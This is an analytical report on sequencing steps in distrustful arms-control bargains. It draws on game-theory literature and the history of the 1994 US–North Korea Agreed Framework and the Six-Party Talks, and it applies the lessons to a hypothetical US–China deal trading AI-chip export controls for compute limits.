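# Action-for-Action Sequencing in North Korea and Libya, and the Order of Steps in a US–China Deal on AI Chips

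## Why the order of steps matters when neither side trusts the other

In arms control, sequencing is the order in which the parties to a deal carry out their promises. The order matters most when the parties distrust each other and no court can enforce the deal. For example, if one government agrees to close a weapons plant and another agrees to lift sanctions in return, the first may close the plant and find that the sanctions stay, or the second may lift the sanctions and find that the plant keeps running. Each therefore has a reason to let the other go first, even though both would gain from the exchange.

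Negotiators in the North Korean nuclear talks adopted a rule they called action for action, under which each side takes a step only as the other takes a matching one. Libya, which pledged in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, followed a different order. The United States and China would face the same choice if they tried to trade American export controls on artificial-intelligence (AI) chips for verifiable Chinese limits on computing power. They have made no such deal, so evidence on how to order its steps has to come from theory and from negotiations over weapons.

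### Relief first, in step, or last

Relief here means lifting or easing sanctions or export controls, and the restrained side is the one that accepts limits in return. Under relief first, the side granting relief lifts most of the sanctions before the restrained side has done much, and risks getting nothing for it. Under relief last, or front-loaded disarmament, the restrained side does most of its part early and risks never receiving the main rewards, which are due later. Under relief in step, or action for action, the two sides exchange pieces of restraint for pieces of relief, and the risk passes back and forth between them.

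The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea began with relief in step, as North Korea froze plutonium production in return for shipments of fuel oil, but it left the largest items on both sides for the end. The Six-Party Talks, which began in 2003 among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States, kept closest to action for action. Libya is near relief last, though its wait was short. It gave up its weapons programmes within months, and most sanctions relief followed during 2004. A chip deal could still fall anywhere on the scale. None of the older cases is a clear example of relief first, which leaves a gap in the evidence.

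Each side would rather the other moved first, so the order is itself something to bargain over. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models bargaining and enforcement as successive phases of one game. Two states first hold out, though the delay hurts both, until one accepts the other's preferred version of the deal. They then face the temptation to cheat on it. If neither state thinks any version would hold, neither has a reason to bargain seriously, and either may sign without intending to observe the terms. Serious negotiations should therefore occur mostly where monitoring and enforcement looked manageable from the start, so the deals that governments do reach are probably easier to enforce than the ones they never seriously negotiated.

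### Bombs, inspectors and chips

A nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms to a few tens of kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States have used plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either is usually the hardest part of a weapons programme.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when some of the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Operators take out the spent fuel, let it cool, and dissolve it in a reprocessing plant that separates the plutonium chemically. Reactors give off heat and reprocessing plants are bulky, so satellites and inspectors have a fair chance of finding them.

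The uranium route is easier to hide. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. Gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders linked by the hundred or thousand, can do this in a hall that looks like any other industrial building from the outside. Freezing a known reactor therefore doesn't stop enrichment at an undiscovered site.

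The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state gives the agency a baseline declaration, an initial list of what it holds, and inspectors compare that list with what they later find through samples, seals, cameras and visits. Finding material that the state left off the list is much harder than confirming that declared material has stayed put, which is routine. The agency's board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot punish a breach, and governments decide how to respond.

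A state can also shut down its facilities to different degrees. A freeze stops a facility but leaves it intact. Disablement makes it slow to restart, for instance by removing key parts. Dismantlement destroys it or removes it. The practical difference is how many months or years the owner would need to get back to where it was.

AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI system. The best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. Developers install the chips by the thousand in data centres. The computing power the chips supply, called compute, depends on their number, their speed and how long they run. Chip controls are US export rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, to the means of making them and to compute rented from others. The US government has tightened and loosened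 these rules several times since 2022. A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the compute that a country or developer may hold or use for stated purposes.

Such a limit is more like a freeze than dismantlement, because the chips survive and their owner could return them to a forbidden use. Governments worry about what AI systems can do, but they use chips as a proxy because they can count chips. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that when nobody can observe performance itself, the parties may have to base the bargain on something observable that neither cares about for its own sake.

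### Splitting the exchange

Schelling illustrates stepwise exchange with two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too. Once one pays, the other is tempted to keep their own money, and since both can foresee this, neither pays. If they instead split the gifts into, say, ten rounds of $100,000, the most either can lose to a cheat is $100,000, and a person who cheats in round two forfeits the other's eight remaining gifts. Splitting therefore limits the loss and also gives each person future gifts to lose by cheating, even if the two will have no other dealings.

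Dividing a deal into small steps also makes punishment more believable. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over one misuse of funds would hurt itself too, so the recipient may not take the threat seriously. The donor can carry out a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse, and after a few cuts the recipient will believe it. Relief granted in instalments allows the same kind of small penalty, because the side granting it can withhold the next instalment.

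Small steps can also help a party that wants to cheat. Schelling observes that when one side can cheat in small increments and the other can retaliate only on a large scale, the cheater can gradually move past the point at which its opponent would have acted. The response to a breach therefore has to be scalable to the size of the breach. Relief has to be designed to allow this, for example as monthly oil shipments rather than a single large delivery.

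One side still has to move first. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). According to Matthew Bunn's summary in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each opening step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes it, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds in kind, the next step is bigger. If it does not, the first mover reverses the step and loses little. Osgood's own rules, quoted in the *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), also include a public announcement with an explicit invitation to reciprocate, and persistence over a considerable time whether or not the adversary responds. This last rule differs from action for action, where an unanswered step stops the sequence.

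Advocates usually point to June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech that the United States would halt nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to the *Clinton St. Quarterly*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a stop to the production of strategic bombers. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that summer. It is doubtful that much of this was planned. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, but the magazine reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until decades later and said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The exchange had begun to stall by the autumn, and neither government had given up anything that closed off its later options. The episode is decent evidence that a reversible first step can draw a response, but it does little to show that a government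 can plan a whole series of such steps in advance.

Low stakes at the start also help each side learn whether the other will cooperate. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) studies a partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other is inclined to cooperate or to betray. In the most efficient arrangements, the stakes generally start low and grow, and the two kinds of partner can soon be told apart. Two cooperative partners can make the partnership work however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, applies the idea to treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals, where a party that would not benefit from a lasting deal may cheat early, while there is little to gain from it. This test works only if the stakes rise slowly, because even a government that intends to cheat has a strong reason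 to behave well through step four if it can see a very large prize at step five.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Osgood wanted reversible steps, and much of disarmament is valuable precisely because it is hard to reverse. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, ask what happens when two players can raise their level of cooperation or hold it, but never lower it. They give disarmament as an example, since complex weapons are difficult to rebuild once destroyed. (Strictly, such weapons are very costly to rebuild, which they say leaves the basic result standing.)

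Irreversibility has two opposing effects in their model. It helps cooperation because neither player can backslide, but it also means that neither can punish the other by backsliding, so the only penalty left is to withhold the next step. If the players tried to jump straight to full cooperation, there would be no next step to withhold, and each would do better by staying put while the other jumped. Cooperation therefore has to rise gradually, and on any path where it starts, it keeps rising but never becomes full cooperation.

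In one simple version of the model, the step sizes can be calculated directly. A player gives up 1 to provide a unit of cooperation, and each of the two players gains λ from it. Because λ is between 0.5 and 1, the pair gains overall but the provider loses. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit received a period from now. On the best path, each step is (1 − λ)/(δλ) times the size of the one before. If λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, for example, the ratio is about 0.70. The first step then covers 30 per cent of the distance, the second 21 per cent and the third 15 per cent, and ten steps together cover about 97 per cent. If δ is no higher than (1 − λ)/λ, which is 0.67 here, neither player contributes anything, because future benefits are worth too little today to keep either of them on the path.

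With smoother payoffs, the players stop short of full cooperation, even though both would prefer to reach it. In an example Lockwood and Thomas compute, with δ = 0.8 and full cooperation at 1, the best path starts with a step of 0.4 and rises slowly towards 0.8. Near full cooperation, the joint gain from going further becomes tiny, but a player still saves just as much by skipping a step.

In the simple version of the irreversible model the opening step is the biggest, whereas Watson's partners begin small. The reason seems to be that the players in the irreversible model know exactly whom they face, and Watson's do not. For two governments with little experience of each other's conduct, Watson's small opening looks like the better guide to the beginning of a deal, and the irreversible model's shrinking steps the better guide to its end. The model's numbers are not reliable here, though,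 because Lockwood and Thomas assume identical players who trade the same thing, which suits mutual arms cuts better than an exchange of oil for a freeze.

### The last step, and the step that will not divide

In round ten of the Red Cross example, no later gift depends on how anyone behaves, so each person does best by keeping the final $100,000. Both can work this out beforehand, so no later gift depends on round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lockwood and Thomas note this unravelling for a contribution game with a finite number of periods and no bonus for finishing.

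A weaker form of the argument is hard to reject. Each side has the least reason to comply at the end, when it has the least left to lose, and a schedule that saves its largest items for last also makes cheating most tempting then. A bonus on completion can help, as can relief that lasts only as long as the restraint does, since such an exchange has no final round. Taken literally, the argument implies that splitting an exchange into a known number of steps achieves nothing. That is hard to believe of real governments, because few reason backwards through ten rounds and most expect to meet again over something else.

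Other items cannot be divided. Schelling imagines neighbours who would each give eight hours a week to have a scout troop, but the scoutmaster's job takes ten hours and one person must do all of it. Two such neighbours would give sixteen hours between them, yet the troop may never start. The usual solution is to compensate whoever does the indivisible job with a concession on another issue, which requires both issues to be on the same agenda. Nuclear bargains contain several indivisible items. For example, half a power reactor generates no electricity, and a baseline declaration that omits half the sites is false.

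Governments often bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows how this can make even a divisible object effectively indivisible: a state that receives strategic territory is stronger in the next negotiation and cannot bind itself not to use the advantage. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The Winter War followed, and Fearon cautiously suggests that Stalin's inability to commit himself may have contributed to it. In a commitment problem like this, both sides may understand each other perfectly and still fail to agree, because the deal would change what one of them wants to do afterwards.

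In a footnote to the same article, Fearon notes that in his formal version, war becomes possible only if the smallest feasible transfer of land suddenly and greatly changes a state's chances of military victory. This matters for sequencing because the parties can avoid this route to war if they can transfer the land in small enough pieces and adjust as they go. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, is behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over sources of future power.

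AI chips seem easy to divide into small steps because they are sold by the unit, but it is less clear that the power they confer can be divided as finely. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of pre-emptive war. If a modest addition of compute could carry a developer across an important threshold, chips would be like the islands, and even a small step could shift power sharply. Stepwise relief has a much better chance if capability rises smoothly with compute, which would make chips more like farmland.

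### A small model of keeping or breaking a deal

The following model combines four quantities discussed above: how much relief is worth, how much a side gives up through restraint, how fast the other side reacts, and how much it can take back. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

In each period, the restrained side gains v from relief and loses d from restraint. The discount factor is δ, as before. The response lag, L, is the number of periods between a breach and the other side's response, including the time to detect the breach. The revocable share, r, is the part of the relief that stops if the other side withdraws.

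If the restrained side keeps the deal, it receives v − d in every period, which is worth (v − d)/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaks the deal, it saves d from now on. It still enjoys the full v for L periods, and after that it retains only the part that nobody can take back, (1 − r)v. The breach is therefore worth

[v(1 − δ^L) + (1 − r)v·δ^L]/(1 − δ) = (v − r·v·δ^L)/(1 − δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good when v − d ≥ v − r·v·δ^L, which simplifies to

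d ≤ r·v·δ^L.

In words, what a side gives up by restraining itself must not exceed the relief it would lose by breaking the deal, discounted for the delay before it loses that relief. Fearon's 1998 model has a condition of the same form for its enforcement phase. In that phase, an agreement is easier to enforce when cheating is detected sooner, the parties value the future more, they gain less from cheating, and the breakdown of cooperation hurts them more.

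Set v = 100, d = 40 and δ = 0.95.

| Situation | L | r | r·v·δ^L | Compared with d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response, all relief revocable | 4 | 1 | 81 | keep |
| Quick response, 40 per cent revocable | 4 | 0.4 | 33 | breach |
| Slow response, all relief revocable | 20 | 1 | 36 | breach |

In every row, the relief is worth two and a half times what the side receiving it gives up through restraint, yet the deal fails in two of them. With a lag of four periods, the revocable share has to be at least 0.49 for the deal to hold. With fully revocable relief, the deal survives a lag of 17 periods and fails at 18. If a period is a quarter of a year, 17 periods is a little over four years, and a hidden plant might stay hidden for longer than that.

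The order of steps matters because it affects r and L. Giving relief first tends to lower r when the relief consists of durable goods, because the restrained side keeps whatever has arrived. Monthly deliveries, or a licence that the other government can suspend, keep r high. Inspections that begin before the main relief shorten L for everything that comes later.

The side granting relief has a condition of its own. Suppose the other's restraint is worth w to it in each period and relief costs it c. Let q be the share of the restraint that the other side could undo if relief stopped, and M the number of periods that undoing it would take. By the same steps, the granting side continues to pay if

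c ≤ q·w·δ^M.

Suppose w = 100 and c = 40. If a frozen plant could be running again in two periods, the right-hand side is 90, which is above c, so the relief continues. If the plant is gone and rebuilding would take 20 periods, the right-hand side is 36, which is below c, so the relief stops. Dismantlement is the outcome the granting side wants most, but it removes much of that side's reason to continue the relief, and the restrained side can see this in advance. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) gives this as one of the two main reasons why states build nuclear weapons even though a mutually better bargain exists. The rival would like to promise continued concessions, but will stop making them once the other state can no longer build a bomb. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019), the deals that hold do so because the other state would go back to building if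 the concessions ended.

Lockwood and Thomas reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. When players in their model can slightly reverse their cooperation, a cheat gains more but also faces a heavier punishment. As long as players can undo only a little, the heavier punishment outweighs the extra gain, and better outcomes become possible. Being able to reverse some steps, though uncomfortable, gives each side a way to hold the other to the deal.

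The mirror condition is hardest to meet when relief is a recurring expense, such as fuel oil that must be paid for every month. Lifting a trade embargo may cost a government almost nothing after the political decision is made, and when c is close to zero, the inequality holds even if the other side has destroyed everything. This may partly explain why Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, a political scientist's blog post, lists Libya among the more successful deals of this type.

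The model leaves out elections and changes of leader. It also treats the other side's response as certain once the lag has passed, although withdrawing relief can hurt the government that does it (exporters lose sales, allies object) and inspectors can raise false alarms. Both sides know v and d, so a cautious opening reveals nothing. And a breach in the model only spares the violator the burden of restraint, period by period, whereas a secret programme may end in a finished bomb that no later withdrawal of relief can undo. Fearon's 1995 article compares states in that position to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, a situation in which tit-for-tat offers no protection because the first betrayal eliminates the victim.

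The model's most important simplification for chips is that it holds v, d and w fixed. Oil kept North Korean power stations running but did little for the country's bomb designers. In a chip deal, compute is both the reward and the thing being limited, so relief could raise d, the restrained side's gain from a breach, above r·v·δ^L even while both governments kept every promise.

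## The 1994 Agreed Framework: a freeze first, the largest items last

In 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It gave the IAEA its baseline declaration only in 1992. The declaration reportedly listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated once, from damaged fuel. But inspectors concluded that it had separated plutonium several times since 1989, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. North Korea then refused access to two suspect sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

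In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, warned that within days inspectors would lose the chance to set aside the fuel rods that could reveal the reactor's history (Los Angeles Times, 1994). American officials considered United Nations sanctions and the military reinforcements that sanctions might require. Instead, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

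### The schedule

The plan was to replace North Korea's reactors, which were well suited to making weapons plutonium, with two light-water reactors, a common type that US officials thought harder to misuse. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil for power stations to make up for the electricity it was giving up.

The United States took the first step with a letter to the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If the arrangements failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would use the same powers to supply both from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress, which controlled the money.

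After receiving the letter, North Korea had a month to stop work at five facilities: the five-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, the plant that made its fuel, the reprocessing plant, and two much larger reactors under construction. The table follows the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) and adds details that the two sides settled later.

| Step | Who owed it | When it was due | How easily it could be undone |
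|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze of five facilities under IAEA monitoring | North Korea | Within one month | Within months |
| Heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year | United States, through a consortium | From the third month until the first new reactor ran | Future cargoes could stop at once |
| Lower barriers to trade and investment | Both | Within three months | By government decision |
| Supply contract for the new reactors | United States ("best efforts") | Within six months | Either side could suspend it |
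| Inspections at minor sites outside the freeze | North Korea | When the supply contract was signed | By expelling the inspectors |
| Safe storage of the spent fuel | Both | While the new reactors were being built | Easily, as the fuel stayed in the country |
| Full IAEA compliance, including an account of past plutonium | North Korea | After "a significant portion" of the reactor project, before key nuclear components | Not at all, once inspectors had the facts |
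| Key nuclear components | Consortium | After full compliance | With difficulty, once installed |
| Removal of the spent fuel from the country | North Korea | As those components began to arrive | Hardly at all |
| Two working light-water reactors | Consortium | Target date of 2003 | Hardly at all, though they would need imported fuel |
| Dismantlement of the old reactors and plants | North Korea | Complete when the new reactors were | Only by years of rebuilding |

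Either government could reverse the early steps within weeks or months, while the late ones would have lasted for years. Between the two stages, North Korea had to account for its past plutonium before it could receive the parts that would turn the new buildings into reactors.

The Framework set no date for this step. The principal American negotiator told GAO that the United States had not wanted to commit to a delivery schedule. The supply contract later defined "a significant portion" as the completion of the first reactor's containment structure, turbine building and other auxiliary buildings, before any major systems were installed.

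That definition protected the United States. Officials told GAO that if North Korea backed out early, it would have gained only some oil and some help storing its fuel, and that if it refused the inspections at the gate, it would own only the "empty shells" of two reactors. North Korea had protection too, because it regarded the postponed inspections as leverage to make Washington deliver. Each government held back what the other most wanted, which is reasonable when two parties distrust each other, provided both still expect to reach the gate.

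The freeze was designed to be reversible. North Korea told inspectors that some machinery in the reprocessing plant needed frequent maintenance so that it would work if the Framework collapsed, and the IAEA let operators run the machinery briefly each month under observation. The last steps included disposing of the spent fuel and dismantling the old plants. In 1997 GAO estimated that this work would likely cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that no agreement required the United States, the consortium or North Korea to pay for it.

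### Late oil, late sanctions relief, late reactors

The freeze began on time. Inspectors visited in the last week of November 1994 and confirmed that the three operating facilities had shut down and that construction of the two larger reactors had stopped. They stayed in the country from then on and monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and inspections at as little as 20 minutes' notice.

The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to carry out the American side of the agreement, and the European Union joined its board in 1997. South Korea and Japan took on nearly all the cost of the reactors. The United States was mainly responsible for the oil, and it underestimated the cost. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million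 a year and other countries to pay the rest. By July 1998, 22 countries and the European Union had given a total of only $52 million for oil, against about $120 million from the United States, according to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998). Kuwait had refused several times to contribute. KEDO bought oil on credit and began 1998 with a debt of $47 million.

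Each year's oil was due by 21 October. KEDO met that date in 1996, but finished the 1997 allotment in January 1998 and the 1998 allotment in February 1999. No oil arrived in some months, while 103,500 tons arrived in October 1996, more than North Korean ports could easily handle. By July 1999 deliveries totaled 1.9 million tons and had cost $222 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999). KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) gives a total of 3.10 million tons by the end of 2001, by which time 3.15 million tons were due. In seven years, North Korea received about 98 per cent of the oil it was owed, often several months late.

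North Korea complained about the late oil, and in May 1998 its foreign ministry warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences if the United States kept repeating "empty words". It also asked the IAEA to remove some seals at the reprocessing plant so that operators could do maintenance. A State Department official testified that the Framework allowed this work and that the IAEA supervised it. The response was well judged, since it broke no rule and reminded Washington that the oil was in exchange for the freeze. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014) shows that American payments to KEDO doubled from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998, and in February 1999 KEDO gave North Korea its first provisional delivery schedule. Cheaper oil also helped, so the improvement was not due to the threat alone.

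Despite the improvement, the American side of the deal remained insecure. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage missile over Japan. The Framework did not limit missiles, but critics in Congress cited the test as proof that the policy was failing. Congress made the next $35 million for oil conditional on the president certifying that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the accord, the Arms Control Association reported in 1999. By 2002 the annual American payment had reached $90.5 million, three times Christopher's upper figure, and payments eventually totaled $403.7 million.

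Sanctions relief came later still. The Framework required both sides to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months, by January 1995. The State Department announced some measures that year, but the main easing came in June 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea was partly responsible for the delay. American officials said in 1998 that incidents such as its submarine incursions into South Korean waters had made it hard to win support for lifting sanctions. The two governments also never opened the liaison offices they had promised each other. One obstacle was that North Korea refused to let the Americans supply their office by road from the South.

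The reactors fell furthest behind schedule. The supply contract took 14 months to conclude instead of six. In July 1998 the KEDO governments were still negotiating how to divide the $4.6 billion cost. KEDO did not sign the main construction contract, which had a base price of $4.182 billion, until December 1999. Excavation for the foundations began in September 2001, and KEDO poured the first concrete on 7 August 2002. The target date for finishing the plant was then only a year away, but the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008.

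North Korea caused some of this delay too. In April 2000, during a dispute over contract terms, it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site, and the contractor had to bring in about 430 replacements from Uzbekistan. The company that had supplied turbines for the South Korean model plant also declined to take part.

### What postponing the inspections did to each side's knowledge

In 1994 American officials expected the IAEA to start checking North Korea's past plutonium production in about 1999. The checks were due only when the reactor buildings were nearly complete, so every construction delay postponed them. The IAEA thought the checks would take three to four years. If both sides had followed the schedule exactly, the finished buildings would have stood empty for years while inspectors worked. Washington therefore pressed North Korea to let inspectors begin early, and North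 Korea correctly replied that the Framework allowed it to wait.

Waiting also destroyed evidence of whether North Korea had secretly removed fuel from the Yongbyon reactor in earlier years. Inspectors needed to know how much plutonium the spent rods contained and how long the rods had been in the reactor. They could measure the plutonium at any time, but to determine the time in the reactor they needed short-lived radioactive products that were decaying away. North Korea had already done damage that the IAEA called irreversible when it unloaded the reactor in May 1994 without letting inspectors select and secure sample rods. The agency hoped to take measurements while American-funded teams sealed the rods in canisters between 1996 and 2000, but North Korea refused, saying it was too early.

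The liquid in the reprocessing plant's waste tanks was a second source of evidence about past production. Inspectors repeatedly asked to install instruments that would show whether anyone was removing or altering it, and North Korea refused each time. North Korea had also covered one suspected waste site with soil and landscaping. From 1995 the IAEA warned that its chance of verifying the 1992 declaration "might be lost".

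American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea had enough undeclared plutonium for one or two bombs. Eight years of monitoring neither confirmed nor refuted this. Inspectors could be confident that the known plants were idle, but they had no reliable record of how much plutonium North Korea had already produced. Even dismantling the plants completely would not have shown whether it already had a weapon.

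North Korea knew what it had made, but it could not find out whether the United States would ever ship a reactor core's worth of controlled equipment to a government it distrusted. Watson's small opening steps are supposed to reveal whether a partner means to cooperate, but here they revealed little. North Korea would have accepted oil for a freeze whether it meant to disarm or to build bombs another way, and a US administration could have paid for the oil without ever intending to finish the reactors.

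The monitoring also left out most of the country, covering only the five frozen facilities and, through separate inspections, minor sites that North Korea had declared. Until the gate, the Framework did not oblige North Korea to accept special inspections, which the IAEA uses to look for undeclared material and plants. Requiring these inspections earlier might not have exposed a centrifuge programme, but it would have given inspectors the right to ask for access to undeclared sites.

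### The enrichment accusation and the collapse

North Korea did start such a programme, probably in the mid- or late 1990s. According to the encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, who coordinated the Framework's implementation at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, said American officials knew about the cheating from 1998. The Clinton administration kept the deal going and was trying to add further agreements when President Clinton's term ended. President George W. Bush took office in January 2001, ordered a review of the policy, and a year later called North Korea part of an "axis of evil".

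At a meeting on 4 October 2002, American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about enrichment, and Washington announced that the officials had admitted to it. North Korea denied having said so, though it later acknowledged a programme. The Framework does not mention enrichment, but it commits North Korea to remain in the NPT and to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment plants. The programme therefore seriously breached the deal's general commitments, while the plutonium freeze, which inspectors were monitoring, remained intact.

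The Bush administration could have made further oil conditional on an end to enrichment, but some officials preferred to end the whole agreement. John Bolton, then the under-secretary of state for arms control, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". On 14 November 2002 KEDO's board decided to stop the oil from December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the facilities, which had been frozen under monitoring for eight years. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and declared on 10 January 2003, eight weeks after the board's decision, that it was leaving the NPT.

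A fuel shortage probably did not force North Korea to act so quickly. At the end of 2001 it had about 296,000 tons of KEDO's oil in storage, close to eight months' consumption at that year's rate. If the stock was similar a year later, the power stations could have run well into 2003. The end of the shipments probably mattered more as a sign that the United States had given up on the deal.

The promised reactors did not restrain North Korea either, although KEDO had not yet cancelled them. Work slowed in February 2003 and stopped that December. The last workers left in January 2006, and the board formally ended the project that May, according to KEDO's history. Wikipedia's *KEDO funding*, a table drawn from the organisation's 2005 annual report, puts spending on the reactors at about $1.5 billion between 2000 and 2004, including $355 million in 2003, after North Korea had left the NPT. Little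 of this would have been useful to North Korea. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* describes reactor components in storage away from the site, and most of the money had gone to South Korean and Japanese companies. The donors kept almost everything of value, but a reward so easy to withhold deters cheating only while the other side expects to receive it.

### The dispute over what the freeze bought

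Critics objected to the order of steps from the beginning, arguing in 1994 that postponing the inspections rewarded North Korea for breaking the NPT and gave it years of secrecy that no other member enjoyed. When GAO's report came out in July 1998, Senator Frank Murkowski called the accord "folly" because the United States might never learn how much plutonium North Korea had diverted. A State Department official replied that the freeze was what mattered, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 July, 1998* (1998). After 2002 the critics had a stronger argument, that the United States had paid for a freeze North Korea could reverse at will while it pursued a bomb by another route.

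Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the Framework, defended it before the Senate in 1998. The Yongbyon reactor had been producing about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. If construction had continued on the two larger reactors, they could by then have been making enough for 25 or 30 bombs. Gallucci thought $50 million or $60 million a year was cheap compared with the cost of moving forces to Korea, let alone using them. He also told the senators that secret facilities remained a risk, and that the deal covered "a known set of facilities".

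Estimates of how much plutonium the freeze prevented vary widely. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, said in 2003 that without the Framework North Korea might have had as many as 100 weapons by then. That figure depends on the two large reactors, which American officials had expected to be ready in 1995 and 1996. North Korea told inspectors that it had made only about half of the graphite blocks for the smaller of these two and none for the larger. If that was true, the American dates were too early and Hubbard's number is too high. A safer minimum is about eight bombs' worth, which the small reactor alone would have produced over the eight years of the freeze at Gallucci's rate.

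However, North Korea still had some 50,000 kilograms of spent fuel containing about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to six bombs. The Framework scheduled the fuel's removal for when the first nuclear components arrived, so it was still in canisters at Yongbyon when North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea soon announced that it had reprocessed the fuel. Shipping the fuel out earlier would have made the collapse much less dangerous, but it would also have removed North Korea's best protection against an American default, and there is no evidence that North Korea would have agreed.

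Defenders add that the United States was also late, and the record supports them on oil, sanctions and reactors. It is harder to say whether those delays drove North Korea to enrichment, because nobody outside the country knows exactly when the programme began. If it began in the mid-1990s, it came before most of the missed deadlines and looks like a hedge that North Korea always intended. A 1998 start would be consistent with North Korea losing patience after waiting several years for sanctions relief. Wit's statement that Washington knew from 1998 establishes only when the programme was detected. It also weakens the defence in one respect, because about four years then passed before any penalty.

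Robert Carlin, a former adviser to KEDO, denies in 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) that the organisation failed. He blames the Bush administration, writing that Washington "pushed it off a cliff". Kim Jong Il could see the building site from the east coast railway, and Carlin believes that a nearly finished plant would have forced him to make a real choice between electricity and the weapons programme, though he concedes that nobody can know. North Korea would also have needed a new electricity grid, suppliers would have needed insurance against accidents, and the US Senate would have had to approve a nuclear cooperation agreement. Before any key components arrived, Kim would have had to let inspectors establish how much plutonium he had hidden, and in 2002 that requirement was still years away.

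## The Six-Party Talks: payment for each step, with verification left for later

The Six-Party Talks opened in August 2003, seven months after North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Bush administration's initial position was close to putting relief last. In January 2003, as Manyin and Nikitin recount, the president said he would consider energy and farm aid if North Korea first verifiably dismantled its weapons programme. By June 2004 American negotiators were instead proposing stages, beginning with a freeze. The parties took another 15 months to agree on a text.

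### The joint statement of September 2005

In the statement that closed the fourth round of the Six-Party Talks (2005), North Korea committed to abandoning "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" and to returning to the NPT "at an early date". The United States affirmed that it did not intend to attack North Korea. The other five governments said they were willing to provide energy, and South Korea repeated an offer of two million kilowatts of electricity, about as much as the two unfinished KEDO reactors would have generated. The six governments agreed to carry all this out in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

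The statement did not list the steps or define what counted as a matching one, and its only date was for the next meeting, in early November. North Korea wanted a light-water reactor, but the others agreed only to discuss one "at an appropriate time". All the parties accepted "verifiable denuclearization" as the goal, but the statement did not specify who would verify it, what they could inspect, or at what stage.

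The compromise on the reactor lasted less than a day. On 19 September the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, announced that the United States had decided to end KEDO. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice indicated that the appropriate time would come once North Korea had verifiably disarmed. North Korea's foreign ministry answered the next day that a reactor was "a physical guarantee for confidence-building", without which there was no basis for a settlement. *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling* (Sigal 2018) treats the American statements as backtracking, but a fairer reading is that the wording let both governments sign while placing the reactor at opposite ends of the sequence.

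### Twenty-five million dollars in Macau

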